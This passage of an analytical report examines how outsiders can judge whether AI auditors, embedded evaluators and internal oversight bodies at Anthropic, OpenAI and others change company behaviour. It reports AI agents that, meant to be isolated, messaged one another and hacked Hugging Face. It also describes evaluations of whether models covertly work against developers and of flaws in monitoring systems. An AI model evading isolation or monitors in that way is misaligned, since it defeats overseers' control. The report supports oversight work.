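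Suppose a funded plan for the change would predate the audit in 5 per cent of cases where the auditor influenced the change and 50 per cent of cases where it did not. Finding such a plan lowers the probability that the auditor had influence from 50 to 9 per cent. These percentages are guesses, but writing them down lets another evaluator dispute them.

The public record suggests but does not establish that Microsoft planned to improve its system before it received the paper. In February 2018 the company said it had "already taken steps" to improve the system's accuracy, according to press coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By then Microsoft had had the paper for about two months, so it could have taken those steps before or after the paper arrived.

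When Microsoft released its new version, it said the improvement addressed recent concerns about errors across skin tones. It had revised its training and testing data, begun collecting more data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. These changes closely match the audit's criticism, but a company that had discovered the bias on its own would probably have made the same ones, so the match is only weak evidence that the audit prompted them. The date Microsoft approved the new data collection would be much more informative. If it was before 19 December 2017, the claim about the photographs is probably false.

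Failing such a test may rule out only one version of the claim. Puri's account counts strongly against the claim that Gender Shades caused IBM to begin a new model, but is compatible with the claim that the audit changed how IBM tested that model. The evaluator should then report the narrower claim instead of abandoning the case or repeating the broader one.

### Contribution analysis, step by step

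Process tracing works best on a single decision. Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, examines the whole chain from a body's work to its effect on the public. It asks whether the body was one of the causes that mattered, without trying to calculate its exact share. An evaluator could apply it to the breast cancer case in six steps:

1. *State the claim and its rivals.* The claim might be that the Board's decision led Meta to remove fewer breast cancer posts by mistake. The main rival is that Meta was improving its image recognition anyway.
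2. *Set out the chain.* The Board makes its recommendation, Meta assigns engineers, they improve the system, the system removes fewer posts automatically, reviewers restore or keep the harmless ones, and more people see information about symptoms. Each step depends on assumptions, such as that reviewers can recognise a medical image.
3. *Gather the existing evidence for each step.* Meta agreed to the recommendation, told the Board in confidence what it had improved, and reported the 2,500 posts.
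4. *Write the account and look for its weakest points.* Nobody outside Meta knows whether the work was already on the engineers' schedule, or what the reviewers decided.
5. *Collect evidence on those points.* The evaluator could ask for the engineers' plans from before January 2021 and for the reviewers' decisions on a random sample of the 2,500 posts.
6. *Revise the claim.* If the plans already included the same improvement for the same month, the evaluator should drop the claim. If they included it for 2023, the Board may have brought it forward by two years.

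Other findings would count against the Board. If Meta's system had improved just as much on subjects the Board had never mentioned, such as classical sculpture, general technical progress would be the better explanation. If reviewers removed nearly all the posts they received, the Board might have influenced Meta's procedure without helping many users.

Some evidence fits both explanations. The Board had asked only for better recognition of images with text, yet Meta also introduced the new system for health content. Meta may have taken the Board's concern more seriously than the recommendation required, or it may already have been working on health content. The evaluator should not count the health work as evidence for either explanation until they find out when it began.

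The weakness of contribution analysis is that a plausible account is easy to write. An auditor, a newspaper and a campaign group can each truthfully claim to have contributed to the same repair, so adding up their successes would count it three times. As a precaution, someone with no stake in the auditor's reputation can use the same documents to write the best case that the audit made no difference. If that case explains the dates and details of the change as well as the account crediting the auditor does, the evaluator should report that the cause is unknown.

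## How can influence be evaluated when the evidence stays inside the company?

Nearly all the records that could settle whether an auditor influenced an AI company, such as engineers' messages and dated plans, belong to the company. Embedded evaluators can read some of them. How much the public learns depends on the agreements the evaluators have signed, and the agreements of late 2026 differ a good deal.

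### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. The highest tier adds access close to an employee's, and only METR has reached it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

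Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's six evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, but customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves the six with few colleagues who can check their reasoning.

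OpenAI made a separate agreement with each of four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
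| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's arrangement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details. Together they allow a fairly close comparison with METR's position at Anthropic.

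| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exceptions | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Contact with staff | Much like a colleague's | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
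| Right to describe limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team rebuilt a monitor because of Apollo's findings. That would be strong evidence of influence, but Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a document to publish it. If only three people knew why the team rebuilt the monitor, asking for confirmation could also expose the engineer. Apollo is at least allowed to tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

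Delaying publication also limits what outsiders learn. OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", which give a company time to repair a fault before anyone publishes it. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole, but a finding can lose its value if the company replaces the system before the public hears of it. METR published its November assessment of Anthropic a week after the work ended. METR and Redwood Research finished an earlier pilot review at OpenAI on 11 August, and its public summary appeared 72 days later, on 22 October.

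The terms of that pilot were also much stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. An outsider can therefore record the company's claim but can't count the patches as verified.

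### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics argue that the November agreements offer much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

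Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article's conclusions with care, but it also cites a footnote in which OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

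OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He thinks it may well satisfy the White House accord but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. The published terms support him, because they give participants permission to talk to their colleagues, which few employees need. In its reply, OpenAI fairly defends starting small but doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

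The lack of Slack access probably matters more for measuring influence than for finding faults. An assessor can find a weakness in a monitor by testing it, but needs to see the engineers' messages from before the test to learn whether they already knew about the weakness.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is a good test of what outsiders can learn under a redaction agreement. It was separate from the embedded programme and began earlier, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic explained in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much broader power than it has over the embedded team's reports.

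METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed test results, staffing data and internal surveys, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence. It had the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

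If an evaluator has no right to describe redactions, its report can look complete when it isn't. Suppose the evaluator relies on ten pieces of evidence and the company removes seven. A reader who sees only the other three might reject a sound conclusion because the evidence looks thin, or accept a weak one because nothing in the report contradicts it. A reader who knows that seven are missing can at least tell that the public evidence is not the evaluator's full case.

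The redactions affected some claims more than others. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, lists what is missing. METR was able to publish a benchmark index to support its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so outsiders can examine part of that case. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR also concluded that AI was probably the main reason for the faster progress, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Readers mostly have to trust METR on that point, and METR concedes that they must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

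Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. An evaluator could publish the spread of opinion without the evidence. A statement such as "Four of us put the probability above 80 per cent and two put it near 50" would give readers more information than a single verdict without revealing trade secrets.

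Readers can also compare an evaluator's conclusions with what the company says elsewhere. Cotra points out that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. A company can face legal claims for misleading investors, so the filing gives METR's conclusion some support, although both probably draw on much of the same internal data.

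McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. If that analysis includes evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, readers can check whether METR described that evidence fairly. Agreements could make such checks routine by giving each redaction an expiry date, since a detail that would help a competitor today may be harmless in two years.

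### Payment and good relations

METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could probably afford to pay for the computing it gets free from AI companies, but donations can't buy access to unreleased models, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* shows where that pressure could affect what the public reads. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in its public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. An evaluator who needs that approval may soften a sentence to avoid an argument, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

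When an evaluator discloses a conflict of interest, readers learn that the pressure exists but not how much it changed the evaluator's judgements. Someone with access to the private reports could estimate this by comparing them with the public version. If a private report described a safeguard as "inadequate" and the public report described it as having "room for improvement", confidentiality would not explain the change. Several such changes, all in the company's favour, would be evidence that the evaluator had been too accommodating.

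There is also doubt about Goodfire's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. The work could still be just as useful, because Goodfire mainly writes for researchers who can fix the problems it finds. It should therefore be judged mostly by those fixes, and it can't replace an assessor whose main job is to inform the public.

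### Will staff talk to the evaluators?

Employees know which tests their colleagues distrust and which incidents were never reported, so their willingness to talk to evaluators is an early indicator of whether an audit can work. Without naming anyone, an evaluator can publish how many employees accepted an invitation to a private interview and how many came forward on their own.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily that willingness could weaken. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during an outside investigation into a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face.

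Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three researchers warned OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking.

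OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed this, that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects these statements. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluation.

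The public statements do not show which account is right. The effect on other employees could be much the same, because an engineer who can't tell which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid evaluators altogether. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company could reduce the damage by giving staff a clear written rule about what they may share. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company's November plans for two METR assessments suggest that it did not pull back entirely, although METR had proposed a broader investigation.

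Suppose an evaluator invites 25 employees to private interviews in September and 20 agree. After a dismissal in October, the evaluator invites another 25 and 11 agree. The fall from 80 to 44 per cent may reflect fear, or the team may have been busy with a release. Inviting staff to discuss an uncontroversial subject, such as office software, at the same time would help separate the two explanations. If people are happy to discuss that but not safety tests, workload is probably not the reason.

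A company can easily distort this indicator by letting evaluators interview only people who will accept, or by having managers tell staff to attend. Evaluators should therefore also record how many interviews revealed something that the documents did not.

Anonymous surveys can reach people who won't risk an interview, but in a small team even an anonymous answer may be easy to trace. Statisticians use a technique called randomised response to deal with this. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but the evaluator can still estimate the total:

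estimated true share = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1

Suppose 39 of 60 people (65 per cent) answer "yes" to the question "Have you held something back from an evaluator because you feared the consequences?" The estimated true share is then 30 per cent. The protection makes the result much less precise. With 60 people, the true share could plausibly be from 6 to 54 per cent. With 600 people and the same proportion of answers, the range would be about 22 to 38 per cent. The method therefore suits a whole company better than a single safety team.

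### Recording dates before anyone knows the result

If a company and its auditor both record what they know as they work, a later reviewer depends much less on memory. The auditor's log should show when the auditor made each finding and first mentioned it to the company, who decided what to do, and when someone retested the system. It should start with the first conversation. METR's two-version review of Anthropic's February report, for example, could not show what the two organisations had settled before the first version.

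The company should also record its plans before the audit begins. For each known fault, it would list the planned repair, the person responsible, the budget and the deadline. A reviewer can then check whether the auditor told the company anything new.

The date of this list matters. A company that learns in March that an audit is coming in June may spend April planning repairs. If it records its plans in May, those repairs will look independent of the audit even though the company planned them in anticipation of it. Recording plans every three months, whether or not an audit is due, would largely solve this problem.

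A company can prove that it had written a plan by a certain date without publishing the plan. It runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different string, so a reviewer with access to the confidential file can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered it. The company could still prepare several plans, publish a string for each, and later produce the most convenient one, so it should publish a single string for one complete list of its plans.

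### A second reader and published totals

Someone other than the auditor can read the confidential evidence and tell the public whether the published version is fair. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers still had to trust METR, but no longer had to rely only on the company that made the redactions.

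In 2026 Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5, an AI model, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and opened with a statement that having a Claude model review Anthropic's own assessment was a conflict of interest. A model can search far more messages than a person in that time, so it may be a good way to find contradictions. However, this model was not independent, because Anthropic trained it and decided what to ask it.

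A second reader can also test whether a company redacts evidence selectively. Suppose an audit report uses 20 pieces of evidence, ten favourable to the company and ten unfavourable, and the company redacts three of the favourable pieces and eight of the unfavourable ones. If it had chosen 11 pieces at random, at least eight would have been unfavourable only about 3 per cent of the time. The reader can publish these totals without revealing any of the evidence. The imbalance does not prove bad faith, because details of a serious weakness may be more dangerous to publish than good news, but the reader can ask the company to explain it.

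Totals can protect secrets in other parts of an audit as well. A company could publish how many serious findings it accepted, refused, repaired and left open. Small totals can still be risky, since "one serious fault in the login system, still open" would help an attacker. The company could leave out the system's name until someone has retested the repair.

### An example with forty findings

Suppose an embedded evaluator reports 40 findings and the company accepts 30. A second reader checks the plans the company recorded before the audit and finds 12 of the 30 already there. Six months later, the reader retests the other 18 and can verify that the company has made 10 of the changes.

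| What happened | Findings | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Company refused | 10 | 25% |
| Accepted, already in a dated plan | 12 | 30% |
| Accepted and new, verified after six months | 10 | 25% |
| Accepted and new, not verified | 8 | 20% |

The company can truthfully announce that it accepted 75 per cent of the findings, but new and verified change amounts to 25 per cent. It could also quote 56 per cent by counting only the 18 new findings. The published result should therefore always include the full table.

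The 25 per cent is a better guide to the evaluator's influence than the 75 per cent, but it isn't exact. The company may have made some of the eight changes that the reader couldn't verify. If it made all eight, the share would be 45 per cent. But engineers might have noticed some of the ten faults a month later without help, and a plan written before the audit cannot show this. The reader could ask how long each of the ten faults had existed. An evaluator deserves more credit for finding a fault that staff had overlooked for two years than for finding one that appeared the previous week.

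The evaluator may also have influenced the 12 planned repairs. If the company finished five of them at least three months early because the evaluator had shown how serious the faults were, the reader should report those five separately, because speeding up a planned repair helps users but is different from finding a new fault.

### Who could run such an evaluation, and how could a company game it?

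The embedded evaluator has the best access but would be grading its own influence. The company's internal audit department could check the dates, but it works for the company. It would be better for an accounting firm to check the dated plans and add up the totals, while technical staff from another evaluation organisation retest the repairs. Few organisations can do the technical part, and they may go easy on one another if each expects to be reviewed by the others later. An outside body could reduce this risk by using a lottery to choose which organisation does the retesting.

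A public authority could also appoint and pay the second reader. The review would be more independent, but the authority would need a legal right to the confidential records and enough expertise to judge the review's quality. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will see unredacted material, but their task is to check compliance, so nobody will be required to ask which changes the audit caused.

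A high figure can benefit both the company, which looks responsive, and the evaluator, which looks influential. In the example, a company that wanted to flatter its evaluator could leave the 12 existing plans off its list. If it then completed all 12 repairs, new and verified change would appear to be 22 of 40, or 55 per cent. The second reader should therefore compare the list with budgets and engineers' schedules from the same period.

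A company might instead want to show that it needed no outside help. It could record a vague plan, such as "improve monitoring", and later claim that it covered six of the ten new repairs, which would reduce the figure from 25 to 10 per cent. To prevent this, the reader should accept a plan only if it identifies the particular fault, sets a deadline and names the person responsible.

An evaluator could also inflate the figure by splitting one easy repair into five findings, so both sides should agree beforehand what counts as one finding. The company might make repairs only for the retest and reverse them the next week. The reader can make this harder by retesting on an unannounced date and checking a few of the repairs again later. If the company withholds necessary records from the reader, the published table should include how many findings the reader could not check.

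## How can a company's own oversight body be judged when it meets in private?

Embedded evaluators can publish at least part of what they find. The directors and trustees who oversee AI companies from within publish almost nothing about their meetings, although some have powers that no outside evaluator has. Outsiders have to judge these bodies from court testimony, appointment notices, resignations and incidents that became public.

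### The powers of OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 as an advisory group that included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee that September and that it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the four-person panel dealt with the full range of safety and security issues, not only threats to human existence.

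The committee's position became more formal in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with both a stated public purpose and a duty to its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the state's agreement with the OpenAI Foundation, the current name of the nonprofit that controls the corporation. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the corporation's board, according to OpenAI. According to Delaware's official statement (Delaware News, 2025), the committee can require safety measures and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' interests.

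The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, according to Anthropic. They also advise the board and management. The Trust has five trustees at full strength, and none has a financial stake in the company. Anthropic says directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the seven-member board when Vas Narasimhan joined it in 2026.

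The Trust can't halt a model itself, but it can appoint directors who will. However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic says its trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. It also announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, had stepped down to take a job at Anthropic. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might later want to work for the company has a reason to avoid disagreeing with it. A compulsory waiting period would reduce that temptation.

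### How they have used these powers

The best evidence about OpenAI's committee comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for information had held up a release on many other occasions. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and counts it as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the condition about halting releases.

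The testimony is good evidence that the committee sometimes intervenes, but Kolter was describing his own committee's record. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A two-day delay to finish a report is very different from a two-month delay to retrain a model. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays caused them little trouble. Delays caused by questions are even harder to interpret, because the answers may not lead to any changes.

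A more visible delay came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers, and quotes its head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article does not mention the committee, which deserves some credit only if the researchers spoke up partly because they knew it would ask.

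The Trust's documented record consists almost entirely of appointments. These show that the power to appoint works, but not that the new directors decide differently from people investors would have chosen. A vote in which the Trust's directors opposed the other directors would be much more informative.

Anthropic could help outsiders judge its trustees by publishing their advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under the version of Anthropic's safety policy in force in 2025, the company consulted the trustees on changes to the policy and sent them its reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough, and explained its reasons at length. If it also published what the trustees had advised, outsiders could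 see whether the trustees had supported the change, resisted it or obtained something in return.

### A veto that nobody uses

A body that never blocks anything may have no real power. Or it may be so respected that managers drop plans they expect it to reject before those plans reach a meeting. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the second possibility in the 1930s as the "rule of anticipated reactions". For example, a legislature that expects a president to veto a bill may rewrite it first, so a count of vetoes understates the president's influence.

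Two other explanations fit the same record. The members may sincerely agree with management about nearly everything, especially if management helped choose them, or nobody may be telling them about the plans they would oppose.

A lack of refusals is weak evidence that an oversight committee is powerless. Suppose a committee reviews 25 releases and blocks none. A powerless committee would produce that record every time, and a respected one might produce it 80 per cent of the time. An evaluator who began with even odds between the two should raise the chance that the committee is powerless only to 56 per cent. Suppose the evaluator then learns that staff substantially changed six of the releases before the meeting and wrote down that they expected the committee to object. If the chance of finding this is 5 per cent with a powerless committee and 60 per cent with a respected one, the chance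 that this committee is powerless falls to about 9 per cent. These percentages are guesses, but they show why an evaluator can learn more from changes made in anticipation of an objection than from a lack of refusals.

| What to observe | If the body is powerless | If the body is respected | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans changed or withdrawn before a meeting | Rare, or for unrelated reasons | Fairly common, with notes about likely objections | Managers may ask for too much so that they can appear to give way |
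| When the body first hears of a plan | After the company has promised it to customers | While it is still cheap to abandon | Early notice may cover only easy subjects |
| Whether it can commission its own work | It relies on management's briefings | It hires testers and chooses their questions | A budget may exist but go unspent |
| Dissent on record | None, or objections that nobody answers | Split votes and written replies | Like-minded members may have no reason to dissent |
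| What follows a refusal | The company goes ahead or replaces the members | The plan stops, or returns in a safer form | The company may not have wanted the plan much |

The last row deserves the most weight, because only a refusal forces the company to choose between what it wants and what the body wants. Refusals are also the rarest kind of evidence, so evaluators will usually depend on the other rows.

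### Who told the committee?

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which raises the question of when the committee heard about problems. Not For Private Gain gives the dates. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June, responders at the company linked suspicious activity to one of its tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company disclosed the hack on 21 July.

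Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If it heard about them in June and did nothing, its judgement was poor. If it first heard in late July, its judgement was never tested, and the fault lay in how information reached it. OpenAI later announced that the committee would oversee the investigation, which was a proper use of its authority but came after the harm.

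A veto over releases would have helped little anyway, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring. But a committee with power over releases can still be uninvolved in the months before, when a model is already dangerous. Counting the releases it delays doesn't measure its oversight during that period.

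Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the corporation, and the committee's members work part-time. The agreements require the corporation to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, but what it has supplied is not public. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later evaluated models for the US government, joined the committee in September 2026. He should be able to ask better technical questions, so an evaluator could compare the committee's requests before and after he arrived. The comparison would have to allow for the hacking incident, which probably made everyone at OpenAI more cautious.

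In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued that developers of the most advanced AI should each have an internal audit function, as large companies in other industries already do. This team of employees would be independent of management, report directly to the board, and check whether the company's risk management works as intended. Schuett saw three main benefits: the auditors could find practices that do not work, the directors would get information that had not passed through management, and staff would have somewhere to take their concerns.

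Internal auditors have no veto and the company pays their salaries, so they could become timid or merely reassure the directors. Schuett's case also rests mostly on experience in other industries. Still, a company can fairly easily measure how well its auditors keep the committee informed. Suppose staff logged 12 serious incidents in a year, and the committee heard of five within a week, four more within three months and three not at all. If the next year's auditors made sure the committee heard of every serious incident, they would have improved what it knows, even if it made the same decisions.

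### What resignations reveal

Members of an oversight body that meets in private sometimes speak publicly when they resign. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed.

In 2022 Axon asked the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop armed drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, writing that they had pleaded with the company not to make the announcement. Axon paused the project within days.

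Nine members left, but only eight had voted against the police trial, so at least one of those who left had not. This suggests the departing members objected to how Axon had treated the board as well as to the drone.

The resignations are strong evidence that the board could not stop something the chief executive badly wanted. Axon knew the board's view on this one decision and announced a more ambitious plan anyway. The resignations are much weaker evidence about the board's influence over the previous four years. The departing members credited the board with keeping face recognition off the cameras and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media. They had some reason to exaggerate, but Axon had cited the board's advice in 2019 when it had no need to.

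An oversight body's influence may also not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Axon may have changed its position because the technology had improved, or because the people who had objected were gone. An evaluator who stopped looking in 2019 would have recorded a lasting success and missed the later change.

It is also unclear whether the resignations caused the pause. Axon's announcement had drawn wide criticism, and the company would probably have felt some pressure even if every member had stayed. If resigning did achieve what voting had not, it was a step the members could take only once, and it ended their access to Axon's plans.

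Board members may stay because the company listens to them, but also because the position is prestigious or a worse replacement seems likely, so a lack of resignations doesn't show that a board is content. A confidentiality agreement can also prevent members who resign in protest from saying why. One trustee left Anthropic's Trust to join the company, which doesn't show whether the company welcomed the Trust's advice.

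Google's 2019 advisory council failed for a different reason, a dispute over its membership. Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March, with eight outside members who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

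Google's council had given no advice before it collapsed, so its collapse can't show whether Google would have followed any. It does show that Google had chosen members whom many of its staff would not accept. Listing Axon's and Google's boards together as "failed ethics boards" would group a board that its company overruled with one that never started work.

### A police committee that publishes its minutes

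West Midlands Police, one of the largest forces in England, has handled secrecy differently. In 2019 the force and the region's elected Police and Crime Commissioner created a data ethics committee of outside members. It reviews proposals to use data and AI, many of them from the force's analytics laboratory. The committee can advise the force to go ahead, make changes or stop, but the chief constable decides, which gives it less formal power than OpenAI's committee. However, it publishes its papers and minutes, so outsiders can follow a proposal from one meeting to the next.

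In 2020 the committee's published papers showed that developers had found an error in the training data for a system meant to predict who would commit a first violent offence with a gun or knife. Once corrected, the system was much less accurate than they had believed. The committee unanimously refused a proposal to continue with it in its existing form. *Wired* magazine then reported the story from the published papers.

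The committee can't take credit for finding the error, because the developers found it, and they might have abandoned the system even without the committee's advice. But anyone can see what the committee knew, when it knew it and what it recommended. None of this is public for the two delays that Kolter described.

Marion Oswald and colleagues examined the committee's influence in a preliminary study published in 2024, analysing its documents and interviewing people involved in its work. Their findings were broadly favourable. They found that the committee's questions had made the force think harder about its projects, but that members needed to hear more about what the police did with the advice and how the tools performed in use. The study is therefore better evidence that the committee influenced proposals than that it affected the people whom the police stop, search or arrest.

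Oswald had chaired the committee herself, so the team knew it unusually well, but the research was not fully independent. The study also had no comparison group. A stronger design would list every change the committee requested, check which ones appear in the next version of each project, and compare the results with similar projects at a force without such a committee. Two people with no connection to either force could code the minutes.

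Even excellent minutes cover only the matters brought to a committee. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was the source of false information in a report about football supporters, which described a match that never took place. Before blaming the committee, an evaluator would need to know whether anyone had asked it about using Copilot in this way, since an officer can open a chatbot without starting a project that anyone would think to submit for review.

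An AI company could not publish minutes that explain how to defeat its safeguards. Officers and engineers may also speak less frankly if they know outsiders will read them. But most of what an evaluator needs is not technical, and OpenAI could publish when its committee first heard of each planned release, how the members voted, what conditions they set and whether anyone checked that those conditions were met. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual mission report that the agreements require, when and how the committee used its powers.

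### What scores for safety frameworks measure

When a body meets in secret, outsiders may turn to the documents that establish it. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI took this approach with the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, scoring each on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, if the framework did not mention the practice, to 100 per cent, if it met the highest standard.

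For governance as a whole, the median score was 20 per cent. Anthropic did best with 49 per cent, and OpenAI got 35. The scores for independent oversight varied widely:

| Feature of the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
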